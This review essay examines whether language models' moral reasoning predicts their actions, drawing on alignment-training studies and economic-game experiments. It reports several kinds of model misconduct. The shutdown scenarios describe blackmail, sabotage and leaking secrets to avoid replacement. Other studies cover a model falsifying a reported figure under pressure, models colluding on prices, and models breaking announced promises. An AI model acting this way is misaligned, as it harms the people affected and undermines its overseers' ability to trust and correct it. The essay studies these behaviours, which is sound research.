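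Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, made both comparisons. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. In one conversation, the model says what Dana should do. In a separate conversation, it plays Dana and picks an action by replying with a single letter. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model from the research institute Ai2, said Dana should enter 38, but when playing Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

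Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure, so the switch from judging to acting can't explain the whole gap. Reblitz-Richardson also found a gap in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not in Tulu 3, which Ai2 built from the same Llama base. The two models differ only in the training that turned that base into an assistant, so this training can determine whether a model acts on its own moral judgement. Meta's and Ai2's training differed in many ways, however, so the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible.

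The two models with a gap made the wrong choice less often when they first reasoned about what was at stake. An equally long task with no moral content helped less, so the subject of the reasoning mattered. This is direct evidence that norm-citing text can influence conduct, at least in small models choosing from a fixed set of options.

Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule and away from protecting the third party. A model like this might write about the tenant's interests but refuse the landlord because of a rule against false deadlines, in which case it would not protect her without that rule.

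Reasoning can also make a model's advice match its declared values less closely. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models which of ten values, such as security and benevolence, they would encourage when advising someone with a personal problem. The models then gave the advice, either immediately or after four written steps of reasoning, and another model labeled the values it supported. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 when it reasoned first. Scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also fell, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 0.48 to 0.50.

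Rakshit and colleagues see this as reasoning that appears principled but doesn't match the model's behaviour. That may be too harsh, because good deliberation sometimes involves considering a value and then setting it aside. Someone might think seriously about a friend's ambition and still advise her to stay in her job. Their result does show that asking a model to reason doesn't reliably make it act on its declared values.

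Training can also change the reasons models give. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) shifted models' usual justifications. For instance, a Qwen model gave more self-interested reasons after training on norm-breaking examples. But a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, could still push the justifications in either direction, so they are poor evidence of a stable preference.

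### Teaching the rules along with the answers

If rewarding approved answers leaves a model's reasoning unconstrained, developers can train on the reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version of this method, which the company used for o1 and its other reasoning models of the time. OpenAI first gave a model the company's written safety policies and had it reason about them before answering difficult prompts. It then removed the policies from the prompts, kept the best examples of reasoning and answers, and trained the model on them. This meant the model had to learn what the policies said and how to apply them without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trained the model further with rewards from another model that could read the policies.

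In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, identifies the trick and goes through the relevant policy. It then refuses in one sentence, without giving a reason. All the norm-citing language is in the reasoning, where it could affect the decision.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and at answering harmless questions. It also reported that o1 generalised well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. But o1 differed from the other models in far more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show what effect learning the policies had. Most jailbreaks are also easy to recognise, and being able to recognise them may not help a model when a deceptive request looks like ordinary correspondence.

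Models trained on another model's safety reasoning are less safe than the quality of that reasoning would suggest. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on reasoning written by separate reasoning models. The small models learned to imitate the reasoning, but some of their answers were still harmful, even with plausible reasoning. Many prompts that had produced a harmful answer produced safe ones in more than half of eight new attempts, so the training had not made the models' behavior consistent.

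The harmful answers were also more like what the student would have written before the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 percent on average across three benchmarks. They conclude that harmful behaviour survives from the original model. The training may also have added the refusals, so that any refusal looks unlike the original. Under either explanation, a student can reproduce the reasoning without reliably making the choice that goes with it.

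### Good examples with and without reasons

Anthropic has published the most direct comparison between training on good conduct alone and training on good conduct with reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three tests in which a model can do something seriously wrong to reach its goal. In the first, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In the second, the model can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over the three tests.

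The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. They then generated the training answers under an extra instruction, for example to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again did nothing wrong in these answers, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent.

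The two sets of examples showed the same kind of conduct, so something in the answers besides the final choice accounted for most of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the reasoning, which here means the explanation in the visible answer, since the training examples had no hidden chain of thought. The extra instruction may also have changed the answers in other ways, perhaps by making the assistant more deferential or more open about the conflict. A set of equally careful answers without moral reasons would help separate these explanations.

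A model could behave well in these tests because it has learned what such tests look like. This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of the same type. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The better evidence therefore comes from a third set of examples, which looks nothing like the tests and in which people ask for advice about their own dilemmas. For instance, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval, and Claude discusses the trade-offs and who ought to decide.

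These conversations contained no blackmail and required no actions from Claude. Yet training on only 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour to about 1 percent, as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with moral reasoning. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Misbehaviour was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's account of its intended character.

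This is good evidence that learning to explain ethical choices to people can change what a model itself does. Sonnet 4 could not have read about the tests, because its pretraining ended before Anthropic published them. It could still have recognised that a situation was artificial, and training on advice about ethics might have made it more likely to do so.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Models with better recall of the documents also blackmailed less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But training on more documents would be expected to improve both measures, whether or not recall itself affected conduct. The models also gave different answers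 when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned to describe the character more fully than they had adopted it.

### The same examples with different reasons

The reasons given for a preference can affect how a model generalizes from examples of it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining the same set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by the value of affordable goods, and the second's by enthusiasm for America. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as a liking for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

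The examples were identical, so the difference must have come from the reasons the models had learned first. When the researchers changed the reason, the later choices changed too, which is a version of the test for a sincere reason, applied to training. But the choices only expressed preferences, with nothing at stake.

Li and colleagues then tested the method in scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. They trained the models on documents about why an AI should not put its own survival first, then on short conversations that followed the same principles. The table gives the rates of misbehaviour.

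| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to this result alone. With far more conversations, the method based on deliberative alignment caught up on Qwen3-32B, with both methods near zero. The explanations may therefore mainly reduce the number of training examples needed. The models had trained on single exchanges, so working through a mailbox was new to them, but the documents had dealt directly with the subject of the test, fear of replacement. Li and colleagues did not establish whether the models behaved better because they recognised the situation as a test of that subject.

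Another experiment tested whether explaining rules does more than adding rules. Three groups of models learned the same five rules. One group got only the rules, another also got the reasons for them, and the third also got many detailed subrules, matched in total length to the reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

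### Training a moral preference into a game player

The blackmail tests measure whether a model avoids a flagrant wrong. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to cooperate for a particular reason and then examined its choices in social dilemmas. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Each training set had 400 worked examples, which calculated the best strategy step by step. One set was for a purely self-interested player. The other was for a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea that economists have adapted from Kant:

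value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × points expected against a typical opponent + κ × points if the opponent used the same strategy

The self-interested player has κ = 0 and the Kantian player κ = 0.5. Suppose each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first. The table compares two strategies that differ only in how they respond to a cooperative first move, using Lu and colleagues' assumptions about how the opponent behaves.

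| Response to cooperation | Against a typical opponent | If both players do it | Kantian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |

The self-interested player defects to gain 1.5 extra points, while the Kantian player cooperates because two players who exploit each other average only 62.

Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on new payoffs and on two games that were not in the training examples. In the trust game, one player can invest money and the other can return some of the proceeds or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The table shows how often each kind of player made a given choice.

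| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money (trust game) | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts 15 points when the other gets 85 (ultimatum game) | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

The Kantian version cooperated slightly less than the original GPT-4o, but its cooperation depended more on whether the Kantian principle supported it. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, less than the 50 points a defector and a cooperator would average. This removes the Kantian argument for returning cooperation, and the Kantian version returned it only 32 percent of the time. When mutual cooperation gave each player 55 points, it always returned cooperation. The original GPT-4o returned cooperation at least 90 percent of the time in both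 cases. Replies were limited to 20 characters, so the Kantian version followed the principle without writing any moral reasons.

The training carried over poorly to the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 15 points gets 10, so both preferences favour accepting, yet both versions nearly always refused. The training evidently taught something narrower than the two preferences. Lu and colleagues also didn't train a version on the correct choices without the calculations, so it isn't clear how much the calculations contributed.

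They also asked the models about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three versions gave saving more lives as the moral choice, but their answers differed on which car to buy. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers fell when a family member would be on board, while the Kantian version's answers stayed stable. The prompts described the scenarios as hypothetical research because the models had often refused to answer without that description. No purchase followed from the answers.

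In a simulated market with two sellers, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices of the three models, close to those of a monopoly, when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion. The Kantian version set the lowest, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt emphasised competition, the Kantian version priced well below that level. The original GPT-4o, which cooperated most readily in the prisoner's dilemma, thus also cooperated most with a rival seller at customers' expense.

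## Do models that cite fairness and duty cooperate more?

The most direct evidence comes from a public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every copy first chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed, and a group without that option. Each copy then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The researchers sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the rounds and counted the arguments in the written justifications from each set of models.

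| Contributions over time | Models | Average contribution | Decisions with a cooperative argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or rising | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o | 18.7, 14.9, 14.3, 13.7 | 91.5% |
| Fixed | o3-mini at medium and low effort | 11.1, 9.3 | 72.1% |
| Fluctuating | o3-mini at high effort, o1-preview | 12.6, 9.2 | 40.0% |
| Falling | o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.1% |

At least at the extremes, models that cooperated more also made cooperative arguments more often. The most cooperative models used such arguments 63.4 percentage points more often than the least cooperative one. On average, Llama-3.3-70B contributed slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the experiment on which the game is modelled.

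In the middle rows of the table, the models with fixed contributions argued for cooperation nearly twice as often as those with fluctuating contributions, but gave slightly less on average. The bottom row contains only one model, OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024, so the 63.4-point gap compares four models with one.

### What counted as a cooperative argument

GPT-4o read each justification and assigned it to any number of 15 overlapping categories. A "cooperative argument" justified the decision by "fostering better cooperation with other agents". This definition nearly describes cooperating itself. A player that gives 20 tokens will probably mention cooperation in its explanation, and a player that gives nothing has little reason to.

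A separate category, "moral considerations", covered fairness, duty and doing what is right. It applied to 1.0 percent of contribution decisions in the most cooperative set of models and 1.5 percent for o1-mini. The models almost never mentioned fairness or duty when deciding what to give, so this experiment can't show whether models that cite those reasons specifically cooperate more. Moral considerations appeared much more often in the cooperative models' decisions about rewards and punishments, at 35 percent.

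The cooperative models also cited their own payoffs nearly as often as o1-mini did. Economic arguments of some kind appeared in 86 percent of their contribution decisions, compared with 92 percent of o1-mini's. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B contributed everything to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and added that a large contribution might influence how others rewarded it. Contributing everything may be in a player's own interest when players can reward each other.

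### Which way does the influence run?

The prompt asked for the reasoning before the contribution, so the reasoning could have influenced the contribution. But each prompt also included up to five rounds of history, with the copy's own earlier justifications. By round 6, a copy in a generous group had a record of generous contributions in its prompt, along with its own arguments for them. Past behaviour could then have produced both the next argument and the next contribution. Training could also have produced the two separately.

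One robustness check bears on this, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. They rewrote the game as a community project and had the model state its contribution before its reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.8 tokens on average, almost the same as before, so its contributions evidently didn't depend on writing the justification first. However, this was a single run, and from the second round on the model could still read its earlier justifications.

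Another check varied the multiplier on the common pool. Llama-3.3-70B gave between 18.7 and 18.8 tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. Full contributions are best for the group in all three cases, so this consistency doesn't show that the model is indifferent to the group's benefit. A multiplier of 0.8 would have been more informative, because contributing would then reduce the group's total and a model that gave in order to help the group would stop.

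### Between models and within one model

The percentages in the table compare sets of models. They don't show whether any one model contributes more in rounds where it argues for cooperation. In the invented example below, two models play 100 rounds each.

| | Cooperates when it mentions fairness | Cooperates when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 90 rounds (80%) | 8 of 10 rounds (80%) |
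| Model B | 2 of 10 rounds (20%) | 18 of 90 rounds (20%) |
| Both together | 74 of 100 rounds (74%) | 26 of 100 rounds (26%) |

Neither model cooperates more often when it mentions fairness than when it doesn't. When both models' rounds are pooled, cooperation is 48 percentage points higher in rounds that mention fairness, because Model A mentions fairness more often than the other model and also cooperates more often.

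Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A letting agency choosing a model to deal with tenants could reasonably prefer A after reading a sample of answers from each. Once it has chosen A, the word "fairness" in a particular answer doesn't help it decide whether to check that answer. Conversely, two models might mention fairness equally often and cooperate equally often overall, while each cooperates mainly in the rounds where it mentions fairness.

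Even within one model, an association between citing norms and cooperating wouldn't establish a cause, because the situation changes from round to round. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. When all four players were GPT-4o, they kept cooperating at a very high rate. In groups with two copies each of GPT-4o and o1, the GPT-4o players began at 95 percent, but cooperation in the group eventually settled below 50 percent. A model that responds to other players this way may well write about cooperation when they are generous and about risk when they aren't. Its words would then correlate with its choices even if they didn't influence them.

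### More reasoning, less giving

Li and Shirado tested whether writing before a choice affects it by varying how much GPT-4o wrote before choosing in a one-round public goods game, with 100 trials per condition. The model contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Having the model reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by about 58 percent.

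This is good evidence that what a model writes before choosing can change its choice. It doesn't show that reasoning in itself makes models selfish, because GPT-4o's own list of steps could end with ensuring self-interest. Reasoning about what was morally at stake improved the behavior of two small models in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, so the subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

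Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 one-round games.

| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
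| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all eight comparisons. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in training as well as in how much they write. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison, since extended thinking is a setting of the same model, and its cooperation changed least. Still, when Claude could give part of its endowment to another player, extended thinking lowered the average gift from 41 to 32 percent of the endowment. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning.

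The reasoning models also did less to enforce norms in some games. When a player could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party badly, GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. But DeepSeek's and Claude's reasoning versions punished more in that game than their non-reasoning versions did. The effect on giving was much more consistent than the effect on punishing.

Less cooperation also reduced the groups' earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In a mixed group, an o1 player earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

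### When the situation contains a duty

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) adds a moral story, which the games so far have lacked. It introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the profitable choice is also a wrong one. In one version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, but each can gain by underreporting. In another, competing AI companies can violate users' privacy to win customers. In the last, competing manufacturers can choose a cheaper cleaning product that harms the environment. The researchers also ran neutral versions of the games, and gave the models no explicit goal in any of them.

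All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral context. GPT-4o's score, the average share of cooperative moves or contributions, rose from 20 to 68 percent. In the moral versions, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 76 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B scored lowest, at 8 percent, up from zero. The moral choice cost the models money, and none made it consistently.

This is closer to a test of the models' reasons than counting words is, because the researchers changed the circumstances and the models' behavior changed too. However, the neutral games also lacked the business partners, the products and the rest of the story, so we can't attribute the difference to the duty alone.

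Most models behaved best under the contract and worst when users' privacy was at stake. This order is also puzzling, because breaking the contract harmed only the other player, while the privacy violations and the pollution harmed people outside the game. If concern about harm had decided these choices, one might have expected the opposite. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated a business partner better than a competitor. The contract's explicit promise may have mattered as well, but the design doesn't separate its effect from that of the partnership.

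A duty stated in the prompt also may not appear in the model's answer. In one example from the privacy game, GPT-4o concluded that violating privacy "could be strategically advantageous" and chose to do it. The main results compare how models behaved in different situations, but don't include how often they cited the contract, privacy or the environment. The results therefore support the claim that moral circumstances affect cooperation, but don't show whether moral statements in the models' answers also affect it.

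GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but scored 20 percent in MoralSim's neutral games. Half of the neutral games had an opponent that always defected, and some games ended if the model's payoff fell too low. Li and Shirado's games had neither feature. These differences probably explain more of the gap than wording does, since paraphrasing two MoralSim set-ups changed the moral scores by less than two percentage points on average. How much GPT-4o cooperates evidently depends on the game, so a correlation between what models say and how much they cooperate in one game may not hold in another.

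### Cooperation without moral language

More recent models often defect when the game gives them no selfish reason to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the ordinary one-round versions, all the modern models consistently defected, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning. This weakens the idea that extended reasoning makes models selfish. However, the prompt told the models to pursue their own points, so they were also following instructions.

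Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules so that cooperating could be in a player's own interest. Cooperation was highest when players could agree to compensate each other for particular moves, or could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest and by what other rational players would do, which are reasons a purely selfish player could accept.

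*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with small open models. The reasoning models tended to pursue immediate points over lasting cooperation. A short reminder to maximise total points over all the rounds, with no appeal to fairness, made several of them more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest separation between cooperation and moral language. The researchers told each of nine models how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. As before, they instructed the models to maximise their own points. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

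A selfish player can use the similarity score as follows. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *s*, and otherwise defects.

expected points from cooperating = 2 × *s* + 0 × (1 − *s*) = 2*s*

expected points from defecting = 1 × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1

Cooperating is better whenever *s* is above one half. At 80 percent similarity, for instance, cooperating is worth 1.6 points and defecting is worth 1. Many decision theorists reject this argument because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. Others accept it because the choice is evidence of what a similar player will do.

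Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, then returned to defecting as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each of these rates comes from only ten answers.

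A judge model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, then checked the models' chains of thought for 17 kinds of justification. These included maximising one's own payoff, maximising everyone's combined payoff, aversion to inequality, trust, conformity with social norms, and "superrationality", the argument that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision.

Self-interest remained an important justification for every model at every level of similarity. Superrationality became more common as the similarity score rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of the chains of thought. Most models went from never cooperating to always cooperating without a corresponding increase in concern for the common good. Appeals to the combined payoff were mostly absent, so they would have been of little use for predicting whether these models cooperated.

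The superrational arguments predicted cooperation better, but they may not have caused it either. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will decide. These models may have reacted to a high number next to the word "similar" and produced an argument to fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the random scores were meaningless, but still cooperated in some cases when the score was 100 percent.

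### Newer models that state their rule

The selfish instructions in CoopEval and the similarity experiments left models little room to consider others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave newer models a selfish objective too, but made the harm to someone else explicit. One agent can keep a small reward or give it up to check for a hidden hazard in another agent's task. Without the check, the other agent makes an unsafe choice.

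Suppose an agent that checks loses 0.10 points and forgoes a reward of 0.35. The check produces a team reward of 1.00, of which the checking agent receives 40 percent. That agent gives up 0.45 and receives 0.40, so checking leaves it 0.05 worse off. Its partner receives the other 0.60, so checking is better for the pair, but an agent that follows its own payoff won't do it.

Malenfant varied the cost and the agent's share and collected 1,395 decisions per model in which checking meant a private loss. When asked separately which choice paid more, the models answered correctly at least 99.7 percent of the time. The table compares these results with those from the full version of the game, in which two agents can check for each other, have to pass on what they find, and then use the warnings.

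| Model | Checks at a private loss | Checks in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46% | 90% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70% | 51% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 98% | 27% |

In the private-loss experiment, the models' one-line explanations generally matched what they did. Sol compared the two payoffs and chose the larger. Fable 5 wrote that it would lose points by checking but would "not trade safety of the linked case" for a small gain. In this experiment alone, the model that cited safety was the cooperative one.

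The full game nearly reverses the ranking. Sol always checked, while Fable 5 checked in about a quarter of cases. Sol's behaviour fits the single rule of maximising whatever score the game assigns. Each route through the full game is worth 0.55 points if both agents check and 0.35 if neither does. When Malenfant raised the points deducted for a check from 0.15 to 0.40, Sol's rate of checking fell from 99 to 4 percent.

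Fable 5's behavior is harder to explain. In the private-loss experiment, a scripted partner guaranteed that a check would prevent the unsafe choice, whereas in the full game the warning could get lost. About half of Fable 5's output in the full game also failed to follow the required format, so its low rate of checking there may partly reflect trouble with the task. Still, its statements about safety in the private-loss experiment were a poor guide to how often it checked in the full game.

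Malenfant's records also allow an approximate comparison within a single model, which the public goods results do not. In 405 decisions where checking would lower Muse Spark's payoff by exactly 0.05 points, it checked 271 times and declined 134 times. When it checked, it typically cited safety, sometimes as a duty that overrode its instructions, and when it declined, it cited its own payoff. Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern but checked 60 times and declined 345 times. Each model's stated reason therefore appeared to vary with its choice, although Malenfant gives representative explanations and does not count how many fit this pattern.

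Even if the models' stated rules matched their choices perfectly, this would not show what caused those choices. The prompt asked for a line that included a check of the payoffs and a check of safety or format, so the model could cite either consideration to justify whatever it chose. Malenfant therefore describes the stated rules as consistent with the models' behaviour "without identifying their latent causes". This conclusion is right because the experiment varied the payoffs but kept the threat to the other agent's safety fixed.

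### Declared values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra also compared the values models state with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 social topics, such as work and health, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values, they prepared one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, nearly 15,000 actions in all. Models stated how far they agreed with each value and, in a separate conversation, chose between the two actions.

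Shen and colleagues found that models' choices often didn't match their declared values, and that the size of the gap varied considerably between models and scenarios. Rakshit and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' declared values and their advice. So a model's general claim to value fairness is a weak basis for predicting what it will choose in a particular case. Shen and colleagues also found that explanations of the actions made the gaps easier to predict. The reasons a model gives for a specific action may therefore carry information that a general declaration doesn't, even if they don't accurately describe how the model decided.

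The models lost nothing by their choices in this study, not even points. A mismatch between a model's declared values and its actions also isn't necessarily a failure, since the model may have put one declared value ahead of another.

### The same question about people

Psychologists compared moral talk with conduct long before language models existed. Augusto Blasi's review "Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action" (1980) covered about 75 studies, many of them using Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. About three quarters found that people who reasoned at a higher stage also behaved better in some respect.

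The evidence was strongest for differences between delinquents and other young people, and weaker, though still clear, for honesty and altruism. There was little evidence that people at the highest stages are better at resisting social pressure when they have to act. Most of the studies compared different people, so they have the same limitation as comparisons between models. A delinquent teenager and a classmate may differ in schooling, family and much else besides their moral reasoning. Blasi later argued that moral judgement leads to action mainly in people who regard being moral as part of who they are.

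Professors of ethics are an unusually good test, because they produce moral arguments for a living. In "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors", Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about behaviour such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. They also observed some of this behaviour directly, for instance by sending emails that appeared to come from students.

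Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other fields. The groups differed much less in what they ate. At their last evening meal, 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the other professors. The ethicists did not behave unequivocally better than both other groups on any of the issues.

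Schwitzgebel and Rust also examined whether individual professors lived up to their own opinions, and found that the answer depended on the issue. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest link between opinion and behaviour on voting and the weakest on charity, so their views on the duty to vote predicted their behaviour better than their views on the duty to give.

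## Do models keep announced commitments?

When a model mentions fairness in a public goods game, it doesn't specify how many tokens fairness requires, so researchers have to decide which contributions count as fair. If a player promises to contribute five tokens, researchers can compare that number directly with what it contributes.

Thomas Hobbes thought that promises between strangers were unreliable without enforcement. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). If two people agree to trade, whoever delivers first has to trust the other, and Hobbes thought words too weak to restrain greed unless both people fear a power that punishes cheats. He also answered an imagined Fool, who says that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever you gain by it. Hobbes replied that such people can't expect anyone to accept them as allies, except by mistake. In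 a game with one round and no punishment, players have neither a penalty nor a loss of reputation to fear, so if they still keep their promises, they must have some other reason.

### When is cheap talk worth believing?

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and aren't binding. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing.

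Suppose a plumber knows how serious a leak is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a landlord decides how much to spend on the same scale. The landlord wants to spend exactly what the leak requires, while the plumber wants him to spend 0.1 more. The landlord can't trust an exact figure, because the plumber would always exaggerate a little. But the plumber can credibly call the leak "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above it. The landlord then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. For a leak of exactly 0.3, the plumber would like him to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so the plumber gains nothing by moving the boundary. In general,

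boundary = 1/2 − 2 × the plumber's bias

If the bias is 1/4 or more, no such boundary exists and the landlord should ignore whatever the plumber says.

Unlike the plumber's statement, which reports a fact, a promise concerns what the speaker will do. In "Cheap Talk" (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a statement self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'll be at the north entrance" is self-committing when two friends want to meet. "I'll stay silent" is not in the prisoner's dilemma, because a robber whose partner believes him still does better by confessing. Players who care only about their own payoffs should therefore ignore promises to cooperate in a social dilemma.

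### What a broken promise pays

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games with announcements. One was a public goods game with 5 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.5. With three players, each token in the pool returns 0.5 tokens to every player. Suppose all three announce that they will contribute everything.

| What happens | Player A gets | Each of the others gets | Group total |
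|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their word | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Only A contributes nothing | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Nobody contributes | 5 | 5 | 15 |

By breaking the promise, A gains 2.5 tokens and each of the others loses 2.5. As in the four-player version of the game, a player earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the announcement is not self-committing.

### Announcements the models did not write

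In each scenario, Shi and colleagues told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They covered all the relevant combinations of announcements for groups of three to five players, asked each question five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models broke their announced commitments in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

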